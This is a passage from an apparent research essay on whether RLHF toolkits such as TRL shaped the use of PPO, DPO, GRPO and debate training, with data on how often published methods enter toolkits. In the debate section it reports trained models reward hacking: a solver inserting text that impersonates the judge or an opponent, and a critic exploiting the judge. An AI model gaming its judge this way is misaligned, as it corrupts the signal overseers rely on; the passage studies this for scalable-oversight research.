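| REINFORCE with a baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

PPO's result in the last column looks more like a failed run than the best PPO can do, because the PPO-trained Llama's dialogue answers averaged only about 16 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO and 104 for DPO. On summaries, plain REINFORCE beat PPO by only about three points. *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), Hugging Face's announcement that it had added RLOO to TRL, reported that RLOO's win rate was only competitive with PPO's, but that RLOO used 50 to 70 percent less GPU memory and ran two to three times as fast. The evidence that a simpler algorithm is good enough is therefore much stronger than the evidence that PPO is bad.

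The episode still suggests that the field did not choose PPO purely on merit. REINFORCE was decades old and RLOO dates from the same year as OpenAI's paper, yet this comparison, which tested an obvious alternative to PPO, appeared only in 2024, more than four years later. Toolkits built around PPO may have contributed, but Ahmadian and colleagues attribute PPO's standing to its use in the early, influential RLHF papers. Those papers came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not depend on TRL.

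### PPO against DPO

Two other studies from 2024 found that PPO, with enough care, did better than DPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) began by asking why the best academic results often came from DPO when they understood ChatGPT and Claude to be products of PPO.

"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" uses a toy example to show how DPO can go wrong. Of three possible answers, the reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third, and the only training pair prefers the first to the second. DPO's loss depends only on those two answers and reaches its minimum whenever the second has a probability of zero. A model that gives the first answer 10 percent of the time and the third 90 percent therefore minimizes the loss, although nobody judged the third. PPO's KL penalty rules this out because the reference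 model never gives the third answer. The example exaggerates, since real models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but DPO still gets no direct signal about answers outside its dataset.

In one study using Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 percent of the time and DPO's 30 percent, with the rest ties. The gap was much larger on a set of very hard competitive programming problems, where a 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4 percent after PPO and none after DPO, which left it writing meaningless code. PPO's reward on those problems came from running the programs against tests, so the result is good evidence for reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward but little evidence about PPO with a learned reward model.

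PPO improved the model only after changes to its training setup. Xu and colleagues built their version on DeepSpeed-Chat, and with a batch size of 64 it cut the same model's success on introductory programming problems from 38.6 percent to 18.0 percent. A researcher who stopped there might have concluded that PPO makes models worse. Normalising the advantages brought the success rate back to 38.1 percent, a larger batch raised it to 42.3 percent, and gradually updating the reference model raised it to 44.4 percent.

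In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods more evenly. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each method on the same five preference datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, though it was 2.5 points worse at truthfulness and 2.9 points better at coding. The choice of data mattered far more, since the average score with DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the preference dataset.

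A laboratory could use both PPO and DPO. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* quotes Meta crediting both methods for Llama 3's gains in reasoning and coding.

### GRPO and the state of the dispute in 2026

DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, but TRL had no trainer for it until January 2025. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, on 20 January. Eight days later, Hugging Face announced Open-R1, its attempt to reproduce R1, and TRL's GRPO trainer came out at about the same time.

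The lack of a GRPO trainer in TRL is only a weak explanation for the method's eleven months of neglect, because for seven of those months TRL users had RLOO, which does almost the same thing. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, GRPO's advantages are RLOO's multiplied by 1.73, and Hugging Face notes that large parts of its code for the two methods match almost line for line. RLOO had been in TRL since June 2024. The opening of TRL's README used to name supervised fine-tuning, PPO and DPO as its leading methods. When Hugging Face later rewrote it, it replaced PPO with GRPO, not RLOO. DeepSeek's success with R1 explains this choice better than the order in which trainers became available.

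Toolkit developers occasionally invent something themselves. *GRPO-λ* (2025) credits TRL with a variant of GRPO that averages the loss over all tokens in a batch. This is a minor change, though, and no method comparable in importance to DPO or GRPO started in a toolkit.

Since 2024, the evidence on which method is best has become more mixed. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, implemented 51 algorithms in one framework and carried out about 240 training runs on Qwen models, at a computing cost of about $705. On grade-school mathematics, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 58.0 percent with a form of GRPO, 49.1 percent with DPO and 38.7 percent with SimPO, a DPO variant with no reference model. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first with 85.8 percent, and DPO scored 83.9 percent. On harder mathematics, five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another.

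Li also compared DPO with 19 variants and found that none significantly beat it. This is limited evidence that the variants are no better, because each was run only five times, and one averaged 4.1 points more than DPO without the difference being significant. The published results don't cover PPO, although Li's framework includes it.

The comparisons that do include PPO show no clear winner. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports average scores over eight kinds of task. On SmolLM-3B, PPO scored 4.94 and DPO 4.70. On Llama-3.2-3B, DPO scored 6.45 and PPO 6.23, below the base model's 6.33. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) recommends SimPO for most users. It recommends PPO for users whose preference data leaves large gaps and who can afford four to eight times the training cost. Its advice on SimPO fits Li's results at 7 billion parameters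 but not at 1.5 billion.

None of these studies tested a model near the size of today's leading ones, and the ranking changes even between small models. So there is no good evidence that PPO was much worse than its rivals for the same purpose, which strict lock-in would require. Comparisons were also plentiful by this stage. *Back-to-Basics Revisited* covered sixteen algorithms, and *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) seventeen.

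### Where PPO stands in TRL

TRL now has a stable tier, which Hugging Face promises not to break without warning, and an experimental tier, where it may change or remove anything in any release. According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, PPO moved to the experimental tier in version 0.26, in late 2025, along with KTO, ORPO and several others. In version 1.0, released in March 2026, the stable trainers were those for supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reward models, RLOO and GRPO. By version 1.11, the stable tier also included KTO and a distillation trainer, which teaches one model to imitate another's predictions.

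| Type of training | Stable | Experimental |
|---|---|---|
| Generates answers during training | GRPO, RLOO | PPO, online DPO, Nash-MD, XPO |
| Learns from a fixed dataset | supervised fine-tuning, DPO, KTO | ORPO, CPO, BCO |
| Trains a reward model | ordinary reward model | process reward model, which scores each step |

TRL labels its PPO trainer "experimental", although PPO is the oldest method in the library. The label doesn't reflect how well PPO trains models, because Hugging Face decides which trainers to promote by weighing how much people use them against how much work they are to maintain. Hugging Face's current documentation, *PPO Trainer*, reports a test on a model of 1 billion parameters in which a GPT-4o mini judge preferred the output 64.7 percent of the time after PPO, against 33.0 percent before it. The trainer works, but any pressure TRL exerts today is against using it,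 because an update could break a user's code. That gives a student planning a year-long project a reason to avoid PPO.

The tiers also include a failed attempt to anticipate demand. Early on, TRL's developers added a "Judge" abstraction, a common interface for different ways of evaluating a model's output. Hugging Face admits that it "was never really used" because it didn't match how people approached evaluation, and it remains mostly as leftover code. Researchers did want judges, and Ahmadian and colleagues, Xu and colleagues and Hugging Face itself all used GPT models to compare answers. But they didn't need TRL's interface, since asking a model which of two answers is better takes only a few lines of code.

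### What outlived each change

Some of the basic assumptions behind alignment methods have turned out to be easy to drop. If every new method kept the same assumptions, research could still be locked into them despite the move from PPO to DPO and GRPO.

DPO still trains on preference pairs, but KTO and methods that use verifiable rewards do not. The KL penalty is also no longer required in every method. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) shows that it is explicit in PPO's objective, implicit in DPO's and optional in GRPO's. Li's GRPO runs set the penalty to zero, and the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that SimPO has no reference model for the policy to stay close to.

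The early toolkits also assumed that training consists of one prompt, one answer and one score. *RLHF without RL*, a 2024 ICLR blog post, remarked that TRL and trlX barely mentioned environments, the external worlds in which reinforcement learning agents normally act. This design would have made it hard to train a model that uses tools over many steps, but it didn't hold researchers back for long once they wanted to train agents. Hugging Face connected TRL to a library of environments in October 2025, and TRL 0.26 let users give a model tools during GRPO training.

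PPO, DPO and GRPO all still reduce the quality of an answer to one number. Researchers often have richer information and discard it. Ivison and colleagues averaged the separate ratings for several qualities in UltraFeedback, the best dataset in their comparison. Xu and colleagues used a safety dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, and merged them by preferring the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. A model trained on the merged labels can't learn how much helpfulness a given gain in safety is worth.

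The reliance on a single score comes mostly from the objective that OpenAI used in 2019, not from the toolkits. That objective already maximises a single number, so any faithful implementation needs one. The single score would also count as lock-in only if a better alternative were known, and none of these comparisons tested one, so researchers may instead have overlooked the alternatives.

Lock-in is more plausible for the models and datasets that researchers use in their experiments. Hugging Face's PPO examples in 2026 still train Pythia, a model family from 2023, to summarise Reddit posts. Its README examples for DPO and reward models both use UltraFeedback, a dataset also from 2023. Published experiments reuse older models and datasets too. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) tests a new method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with UltraFeedback prompts, "following previous work" from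 2024. The new method wins 25.15 percent of comparisons on one benchmark, against 24.60 percent for DPO. Llama 3 is a strange starting point for this test because Meta had already trained it with PPO and DPO.

Arthur's feedback applies more naturally to the choice of model and dataset than to PPO. Every paper that uses a particular pair adds another result for the next researcher to compare with, and anyone who chooses a different pair has to rerun all the rival methods. Keeping to the same pair is a real problem because Li's rankings reversed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so a half-point lead on one old model may mean nothing on another. Testing more widely also looks affordable, since Li's 240 runs cost less than a laptop. That makes this habit closer to avoidable, third-degree lock-in than anything in PPO's history. TRL's examples may reinforce it, but *Conditional Equivalence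 of DPO and RLHF* justifies its choice by citing earlier papers, and researchers would still have that reason to keep the same models and data if Hugging Face changed every example.

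## Alignment proposals that the main toolkits do not support

Comparing PPO, DPO and GRPO can't show what happens to a method that never gets a trainer, because all three have one. Several proposals for training aligned models, some of them older than TRL, have never had a trainer in the main toolkits. If toolkits lead researchers to overlook some methods, these proposals are a natural place to look for evidence.

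### Eight proposals

Half of the proposals considered here address scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a model on work that people can't reliably check. One is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two copies of a model argue in front of a judge, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a judge who could not find a flaw alone will recognise it when an opponent points it out. In principle, long debates could let a judge check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that a theory of oversight must also explain how training could teach a model to find those answers.

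In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly and repeat the cycle with the improved model. In recursive reward modelling, people judge a model's work with help from models they trained earlier, and those judgements train the next reward model. Process supervision scores each step of a solution, so a model gets less credit for reaching the right answer through bad reasoning.

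Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats a person and a machine as players in a game with one shared reward, which only the person knows. The machine does better if it finds out what the person wants, which gives it a reason to ask. Bayesian reward learning assigns probabilities to many candidate reward functions. When the candidates score an answer differently, the system can ask a person or act cautiously.

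The remaining two proposals use richer feedback. One is training on several people's conflicting preferences. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No ordinary reward model can reproduce these majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. The other is learning from corrections or language feedback, in which a person edits an answer or explains what is wrong with it.

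### What exists for each

The table compares Hugging Face's mid-2026 list of TRL trainers with the specialised libraries that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes.

| Proposal | Own trainer in TRL | What existing TRL trainers can do | Specialised library in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | no | GRPO, with a custom generation loop | none |
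| Iterated amplification | no | supervised fine-tuning on the combined answers | none |
| Recursive reward modelling | no | train the reward model and the policy | none |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | no | very little | none |
| Bayesian reward learning | no | very little | APReL, POLAR |
| Conflicting preferences | no | Nash-MD allows for cycles | none |
| Process supervision | yes, experimental | train a reward model that scores steps | none |
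| Corrections or language feedback | no | DPO on the answer before and after editing | POLAR, in part |

A dedicated trainer would hardly help with some of these proposals. The training step in iterated amplification is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and recursive reward modelling uses an ordinary reward model. Researchers instead lack people to break up questions or judge answers with a model's help. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, defines a problem rather than a particular algorithm, so someone would have to work out what the trainer should run.

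Other proposals fit existing trainers only if some information is dropped. A user can turn a correction into a preference pair by marking the edited answer as the better one, but this discards any explanation that came with the correction. Nash-MD aims for a policy whose answers people prefer, on average, to those of any other policy, a goal that makes sense even when majority preferences form a cycle. It doesn't record who holds which preference, so it can't be used to check whether the same group is always outvoted.

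The specialised libraries are a poor substitute for a trainer in TRL. Kaufmann and colleagues list five, of which only trlX specialises in language models. The imitation library includes the 2017 algorithm that popularised learning from human comparisons in deep reinforcement learning, along with methods that learn from demonstrations. Clean-Offline-RLHF is for learning from fixed datasets. APReL and POLAR both offer Bayesian methods, but POLAR runs in MATLAB, which few people use to train language models. The survey doesn't cover whether anyone still maintains these libraries.

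### Building debate training on top of TRL

Debate is the clearest example of what researchers lose when toolkits lack a trainer, because Google DeepMind has published a detailed recipe for it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model to play two roles. "Alice" solves a competition-style mathematics problem and "Bob" criticises the solution. A weaker, fixed model then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only Alice's first answer when they deploy the model. Bob's role is to make the training reward more accurate.

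Parts of this fit TRL easily. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, users can supply their own reward function, so a researcher could write one that calls the judge and subtracts a penalty when Bob exceeds a word limit. Bob's prompt is harder to fit because the trainer takes its prompts from a dataset, and his has to contain a solution that Alice hasn't written yet.

The easiest way around this is to put Bob outside the model being trained. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes how a model can interact with an environment by calling functions during training. Alice could submit her solution through such a function and receive a critique from a separate, fixed model. TRL would manage the exchange, but only Alice would learn. When Kenton and colleagues tried fixed critics in preliminary experiments, the results were no better than training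 Alice without a critic, and they concluded that Bob must learn too. A researcher who tried only this version of debate, because it fits the trainer best, might have dismissed debate altogether. Whether Bob must learn is still unsettled, because another experiment they cite found that optimising the critic added little, although that experiment imitated training by picking the best of several outputs.

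To train both roles, the researcher has to replace TRL's generation loop with a custom function. Following Kenton and colleagues' procedure, the function would have to:

1. Choose at random whether a group of outputs will train Alice or Bob.
2. For Alice, generate several solutions to one problem and a single critique of each.
3. For Bob, generate one solution, remove Alice's private reasoning, put the rest into Bob's prompt and generate several critiques.
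4. Send each finished debate to the judge, then give Alice the share of votes she won or Bob the remainder.
5. Return only the outputs of the role in training, with the prompts that produced them.

The grouping matters because GRPO measures each reward against its group's average. Suppose the judge votes eight times in each of four debates and sides with Alice 7, 7, 6 and 8 times. Bob's best critique gets a reward of 0.25, twice the average for his four critiques, and has an advantage of 1.41 when GRPO compares it only with his other critiques. If the researcher put Alice's and Bob's outputs in the same group, the average would be 0.5 and the same critique would have an advantage of −0.65, so training would discourage Bob's best critique because Alice usually wins.

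TRL's standard progress report would also be misleading. It shows the average reward across the batch, but Alice's and Bob's rewards always add up to 1. If half the batch trains each role, the average stays near 0.5 however much either of them improves. The researcher would have to record each role's rewards separately and, as Kenton and colleagues did, make early and late versions of Alice and Bob play each other.

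A good programmer could implement this without changing GRPO's formula, but would have to write a new program around the trainer, whereas a DPO user only has to supply a model and a dataset. It would be easier with a service such as Tinker, whose users write the training procedure anyway.

### How an academic group trained debaters

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael of New York University had two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model argue for different answers to a question about a short story that the judge could not read. They chose DPO over PPO for its "ease of implementation and tuning". This is direct evidence that convenience influences researchers' choice of algorithm.

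DPO then turned out to need a good deal of work. It learns which of two speeches is better, but their judge gave a probability of winning, and reducing this to a simple preference would have discarded how much better a speech was. Arnesen and colleagues therefore gave DPO a target probability:

$$P(y_0\succ y_1)=\sigma\big(\gamma\,r(y_0)-\gamma\,r(y_1)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the judge's expected confidence in the debater after a speech, and $\gamma$ is 7. The target is 0.67 if two speeches lead to confidences of 0.6 and 0.5, and 0.94 if they lead to 0.9 and 0.5. Ordinary DPO would treat the two pairs alike.

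They also had to generate the pairs. Each time the debater in training spoke, their program generated two speeches and continued the debate from both. A debate with two turns produced four endings and three pairs of speeches, one pair from the first turn and two from the second. Models trained with two early versions of the new loss beat an ordinary DPO model in 71 and 67 percent of debates, and the final version beat both early ones.

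After training, the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher. Convenience affected which algorithm the group started from, but the lack of a debate trainer didn't stop them from studying debate. They also published all their code.

### Reasons other than a missing trainer

Disappointing results are a strong alternative explanation for why researchers did so little debate training. Two 2022 studies with human debaters found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. Anthropic trained models to debate in 2023 and, according to Arnesen and colleagues, found no significant improvement either. Anthropic doesn't depend on TRL, so TRL's lack of a debate trainer can't explain that result.

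Debate may also have needed better models, in which case even perfect debate-training software in 2022 might only have produced a null result sooner. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, without training either. Adding a critic raised the judge's score (macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect answers equally) by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The three that improved were the most capable pairings, in which the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers.

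By 2026 the results were better but still mixed. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions included text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without him and 77.3 percent when training used the true answers. But Bob also learned to exploit the judge, and he won almost every debate until Kenton and colleagues limited the length of his critiques. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on another form of debate, with rewards carefully matched to the theory, and still found a problem with its incentives.

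Missing tools can lead to weak results, and weak results can discourage people from building the tools. Kenton and colleagues needed word limits and a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep training stable. A shared trainer would have recorded such settings for the next team, as toolkits did for PPO. Without one, some teams may have mistaken a badly tuned experiment for a bad method.

Debate's compute requirements are another obstacle. With groups of eight, the baseline generates eight solutions for each group that trains Alice. Debate generates 16 outputs for each group that trains Alice and nine for each group that trains Bob. That makes 25 outputs for every eight solutions used to train Alice, about three times as many as the baseline, before counting the extra steps that the lower learning rate requires. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language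 Models* (2025) also describes debate training as expensive and reports that developers mostly use self-play, in which a model trains against itself, to produce synthetic data.

The need for human data can't explain much of the neglect of debate, since DeepMind's version uses a model as the judge. It better explains the neglect of recursive reward modelling and language feedback, which depend on people doing slow, skilled work. Adding a trainer for these methods to a toolkit would not supply those people.

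Researchers have also lacked good tests. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that experiments involving people are hard to reproduce, which is why some benchmarks simulate human feedback. Elasky and colleagues found that most of the existing tasks they considered either were too easy for current models or had unreliable answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* appeared only in 2025, seven years after the debate proposal. Without a common test, a toolkit's maintainers have little basis for deciding which version of debate to support.

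### Popular without a trainer, unpopular with one

Including a trainer in a toolkit doesn't guarantee that people will use the method. trlX had an ILQL trainer in 2022, before DPO existed, but TRL never added one. TRL has trainers for both XPO and DPO, but Hugging Face lists XPO's as experimental and DPO's as stable. Usage is one of the criteria for the stable tier, so XPO has probably attracted much less interest than DPO, even though it is just as easy to install.

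Debate is the best example of a method that many researchers studied even though TRL had no trainer for it. But they mostly studied it without training the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models, yet Kenton and colleagues' review of oversight experiments cites seven that only evaluated debates and three that trained the debaters. We would expect this pattern if the missing trainer had pushed researchers toward experiments that were easier to run. It is only weak evidence that the missing trainer had this effect, though, because one of the seven was Kenton's own 2024 study at DeepMind, which had its own training software and still began with debates between untrained debaters.

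## How often published methods reach the toolkits

Debate is only one example of a method without a trainer. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Taiheng Pan, 2026) covers many more, comparing 18 months of papers on reinforcement learning for language models with the code of seven toolkits. Of 1,598 new methods meant for general use, 37 reached at least one toolkit. Hardly anyone proposed the others to the toolkits' maintainers, so the maintainers refused very few.

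### How the count worked

The seven toolkits are TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, NVIDIA's NeMo-RL, Alibaba's ROLL, Ant Group's AReaL, and slime, which the Chinese company Z.ai uses to train its GLM models. All seven specialise in reinforcement learning for language models, offer several algorithms and have at least 2,000 GitHub stars.

A toolkit's public repository keeps a dated record of every change, or commit. Pan wrote a program that checked, at each commit, the places where a toolkit lists its algorithms and settings. Toolkits often use different names for the same method. For example, the setting for clip-higher, a variant of PPO, is `clip_ratio_high` in verl and `epsilon_high` in TRL. Pan matched all such names to a catalogue of 65 methods, then searched the code for paper citations to find methods the program might have missed. The program found 28 of the 37 methods in the toolkits, and the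 search found the other nine.

Pan searched 139,135 computer science preprints from January 2025 to June 2026 and kept the 6,939 whose title or abstract mentioned both language models and reinforcement learning. A paper counted as proposing a general method if its main contribution was a new or modified part of the training procedure, presented for language models in general rather than for a single task or application. A manual review of 200 papers matched this classification for 188 of them.

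A method counted as included once a working version reached a toolkit's main code, in any of six tiers:

| Tier | What the user has to do |
|---|---|
| Default | nothing |
| Conditional default | turn on a related feature |
| Core option | select the algorithm |
| Switch | change a setting of the main algorithm |
| Experimental | use code outside the main path |
| Recipe | run a separate example |

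This is a generous definition, since an example that nobody runs counts as much as a default that affects every user.

### The share that gets in

The 37 included methods are 2.3 percent of the total. Three or more toolkits offer seven of them, and only one paper supplied an unconditional default. That paper is DAPO, which also introduced clip-higher. Since August 2025, TRL has by default averaged the loss over all tokens, as DAPO does. (*GRPO-λ* credited TRL with this idea, but Pan traces it to DAPO.)

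Choosing other toolkits would probably not have changed the rate much. Four more met the criteria, and including them would have added two methods. Pan's list of candidates omits Google's Tunix, which had 2,175 stars in March 2026 according to Hugging Face, so the search for toolkits was not quite complete.

When toolkits add a method, they usually do so quickly. GSPO, which applies PPO's clipping to whole answers instead of single tokens, came out in July 2025. TRL added it three days later, four other toolkits had it within a week, and all seven offer it today. In the same month, 43 other papers proposed general methods, and two of those methods reached a toolkit. For recent methods with exact dates, the median delay from paper to toolkit was 30 days.

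The number of new methods has grown much faster than the number added to toolkits. Pan grouped papers by the quarter in which they appeared and counted how many had their methods added to a toolkit within 180 days. Over five quarters, the number of papers per quarter rose from 72 to 386, but the number whose methods were added stayed between five and seven, so the share fell from 6.9 to 1.3 percent.

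The 180-day comparison is a better guide than counting methods by the date of inclusion, because it gives every paper the same amount of time. Counting by inclusion date makes the toolkits look more responsive, with three general methods added in the first quarter of 2025 and ten in the last. Some of this growth comes from starting the pool in January 2025, since only papers a few weeks old could qualify in the first quarter, while a whole year's papers could by the last.

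A low rate may not hurt the field, since many of the papers may propose near-duplicates or methods that don't work outside the original experiments. Li found that none of 19 DPO variants significantly beat DPO, which suggests that maintainers can skip most variants of a method without losing much. Pan did not test whether the included methods were better than the rest.

### Which methods get in

Pan compared the 31 included methods from 2025 with 150 randomly chosen methods from the same quarters that no toolkit had included.

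| Feature of the paper | Included | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model of 30 billion parameters or more | 41% | 10% |
| Changed a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in the existing loss | 29% | 9% |
| Added a training stage, model or system component | 26% | 53% |
| Had an author from industry | 90% | 64% |
| Set out to fix an observed training failure | 84% | 70% |
| Released training code | 44% | 44% |

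Scaling these shares up from the sample to all 769 general methods from 2025 gives a rough estimate of a paper's chances. By this estimate, about 14 percent of the papers that trained a large model got a method into a toolkit, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest. The figure was about 12 percent for papers that changed an existing part of the loss, compared with about 3 percent for those that didn't.

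The most surprising result is that papers with public code were no more likely to reach a toolkit than papers without it, which suggests that the work of programming a method is not the main barrier. Maintainers also did not depend on inventors to do that work. For 18 of the 37 included papers, someone other than an author contributed the code to at least one toolkit.

Small changes to the loss were not much easier to program. The typical contribution that changed a coefficient added or altered 88 lines of a toolkit's own code, compared with 80 for a new term in the loss and 141 for a new stage or component. The advantage of small changes may be that they are easy to offer to users. Clip-higher, for example, needs only one extra setting, while a new training stage may need a separate trainer.

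Companies' favouritism towards their own papers explains little of this difference. Eleven of the 37 papers came from companies that maintain one of the toolkits, and six of those had their methods added to their own company's toolkit. When Pan removed every paper from such companies, large models still appeared in 32 percent of included papers and 8 percent of the others.

The groups are small, though, and their features tend to occur together. A laboratory that can train a model of 30 billion parameters probably also has well-known researchers, better-tuned experiments and a large audience. Any of these could attract a contributor. The 30-day median suggests reputation matters, because a month is too short for other groups to test a method thoroughly and publish the results. Maintainers have to rely on what they can see immediately, such as who wrote the paper and how large the experiments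 were. To that extent, they pass on the preferences of leading laboratories instead of adding their own.

### What happens to proposals

On GitHub, anyone can request a feature by opening an issue, or write the code and submit it as a pull request. Pan searched all 26,960 issues, pull requests and discussions in the seven toolkits for mentions of the 1,561 general methods that no toolkit had included.

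| Public record | Methods |
|---|---|
| No link, identifier or title anywhere | 1,500 |
| Mentioned only in passing | 21 |
| Requested in an issue or discussion | 15 |
| Submitted as a pull request | 25 |

Searching by the methods' names as well lowered the share of methods with no record from 96 to 95 percent. Maintainers may have considered and rejected some of these methods in private chats, which leave no public record.

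Maintainers turned down or redirected 12 methods. That is under 1 percent of the methods left out of the toolkits, but 30 percent of the 40 that Pan found someone had proposed. Pan examined 88 pull requests that maintainers had accepted and 28 for methods that no toolkit added, which would put the success rate at about three in four. The true rate is somewhat lower, because these counts leave out failed attempts to add a method that another toolkit accepted. People also probably submit the methods they expect maintainers to want, so methods from the other 1,500 papers might not be accepted as often.

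Unsuccessful pull requests most often get no reply from maintainers. Of the 28 unsuccessful ones, 17 were still open in October 2026 after a median of 196 days, and in 13 of those, nobody who had ever merged code into that toolkit had replied. Successful pull requests took a median of 6.5 days. The outcome may reveal little about a method's merits. For example, supporters of a method called CFPO submitted it to TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. TRL's maintainers declined it over tests and documentation, and no maintainer had replied at the other two.

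Reviewers or other commenters raised concerns in 60 of the 88 accepted pull requests, mostly about design, tests or documentation, and the contributors revised their code in 49. The failed attempts differed most from the accepted ones in how often they went unanswered. Half drew no reply from anyone but the proposer, compared with about a fifth of the accepted ones. The lack of replies may reflect busy maintainers, a weak proposal or both.

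### Contribution rules

TRL has a formal route for new methods, described in Hugging Face's *Experimental*. Hugging Face asks contributors to build a prototype outside TRL, move it into the experimental tier when it is ready for early users, and then add tests, a short guide and an example. A method can become stable once its interface has settled and there is "clear interest or adoption from the community". Hugging Face says refusing immature methods would make TRL irrelevant within months. TRL now has more than 75 methods.

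The demand test creates some of the feedback in Arthur's model. A method needs users to get a prominent place, but it is harder to attract users without one. The experimental tier weakens this feedback, because people can try a method there before it is popular. Requests are also a poor measure of demand, since the most requested method in Pan's data received only eight across all seven toolkits in 21 months.

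verl is more open. verl's documentation invites contributions and asks for automated tests "if possible". Many methods become recipes, which verl's recipe repository keeps apart from the main code, each with a file stating which version of verl it needs. Maintainers can accept a recipe without promising to keep it working with every later version, but a researcher who wants to combine two recipes may find that they need different versions.

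slime is much more restrictive. *Contributing to slime* welcomes bug fixes and general improvements to large-scale training but excludes complete reproductions of algorithms and any feature that automated tests or Z.ai's routine training can't check. It sends such work to separate repositories. The stated reason is that slime's development has to follow Z.ai's internal needs first, and that Z.ai doesn't want to publish its research plans. Here a company's own priorities openly determine which methods outsiders can add.

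Pan's counts show the differences. The second column gives the number of accepted pull requests from contributors who had already merged code into the toolkit, and the last four columns cover proposals for methods that no toolkit included.

| Toolkit | Accepted requests from insiders | Proposals | Still open | Declined or redirected | Lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 13 of 23 | 18 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
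| verl | 1 of 27 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| slime | 6 of 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

verl's maintainers declined nothing, but this didn't make verl a reliable route for outsiders, since 19 of the 20 proposals either stayed open or lapsed. TRL's maintainers said no more often, which at least told contributors where they stood.

All three move quickly compared with scikit-learn, a widely used library of standard machine learning methods. scikit-learn's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a rule of thumb that an algorithm should be at least three years old, have more than 200 citations and be in wide use. It must also fit the library's interface and outperform existing methods in at least some areas. The requirements are strict because volunteers do much of the work and have to maintain an algorithm long after its contributor has lost interest. Gaël Varoquaux, one of the maintainers, wrote in 2023 that the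 bar had become even higher because the maintainers were prioritizing documentation and better support for data tables over new algorithms.

Under the three-year rule, TRL could not have added DPO until May 2026 and could not add GRPO until February 2027. All 1,598 methods in Pan's pool would still be too recent. However, scikit-learn makes exceptions for clear improvements to widely used methods, and GRPO might have qualified.

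A rule like scikit-learn's gives other researchers time to find out whether a method works, but it also means the library can't help an unknown method gain its first users. The reinforcement learning toolkits risk including methods that turn out not to work. Their maintainers later removed only four of 114 additions of recent methods.

### Changes to the loss and changes to sampling

Pan also sorted the general methods by the part of training they change. One group changes how the loss limits updates, how it corrects for answers that a slightly different version of the model wrote, or how it averages over tokens. Ten of these 187 methods (5.3 percent) reached a toolkit. Another group changes rollout sampling, which determines the answers the model learns from, or credit assignment, which determines how much each part of an answer contributed to the reward. Four of these 554 methods (0.7 percent)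 reached a toolkit.

The lack of official support clearly did not stop researchers from inventing methods in the second group and publishing a first paper on them. The group accounts for more than a third of all the general methods, and rollout sampling is the largest category of all.

Methods that change the sampling may not need official support, because a researcher can often make the change from outside the toolkit, whereas changing the loss usually means editing the trainer itself. Debate training in TRL, for example, would use a custom generation loop. Pan counted only what is in the toolkits' own code, so the count misses changes made outside it. The contrast also depends on giving each paper a single label. Dynamic sampling, which skips groups of answers that all earned the same reward, is available in six of the seven toolkits. But it comes from the DAPO paper, which Pan must have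 put in a different group, since no paper in the second group reached three toolkits.

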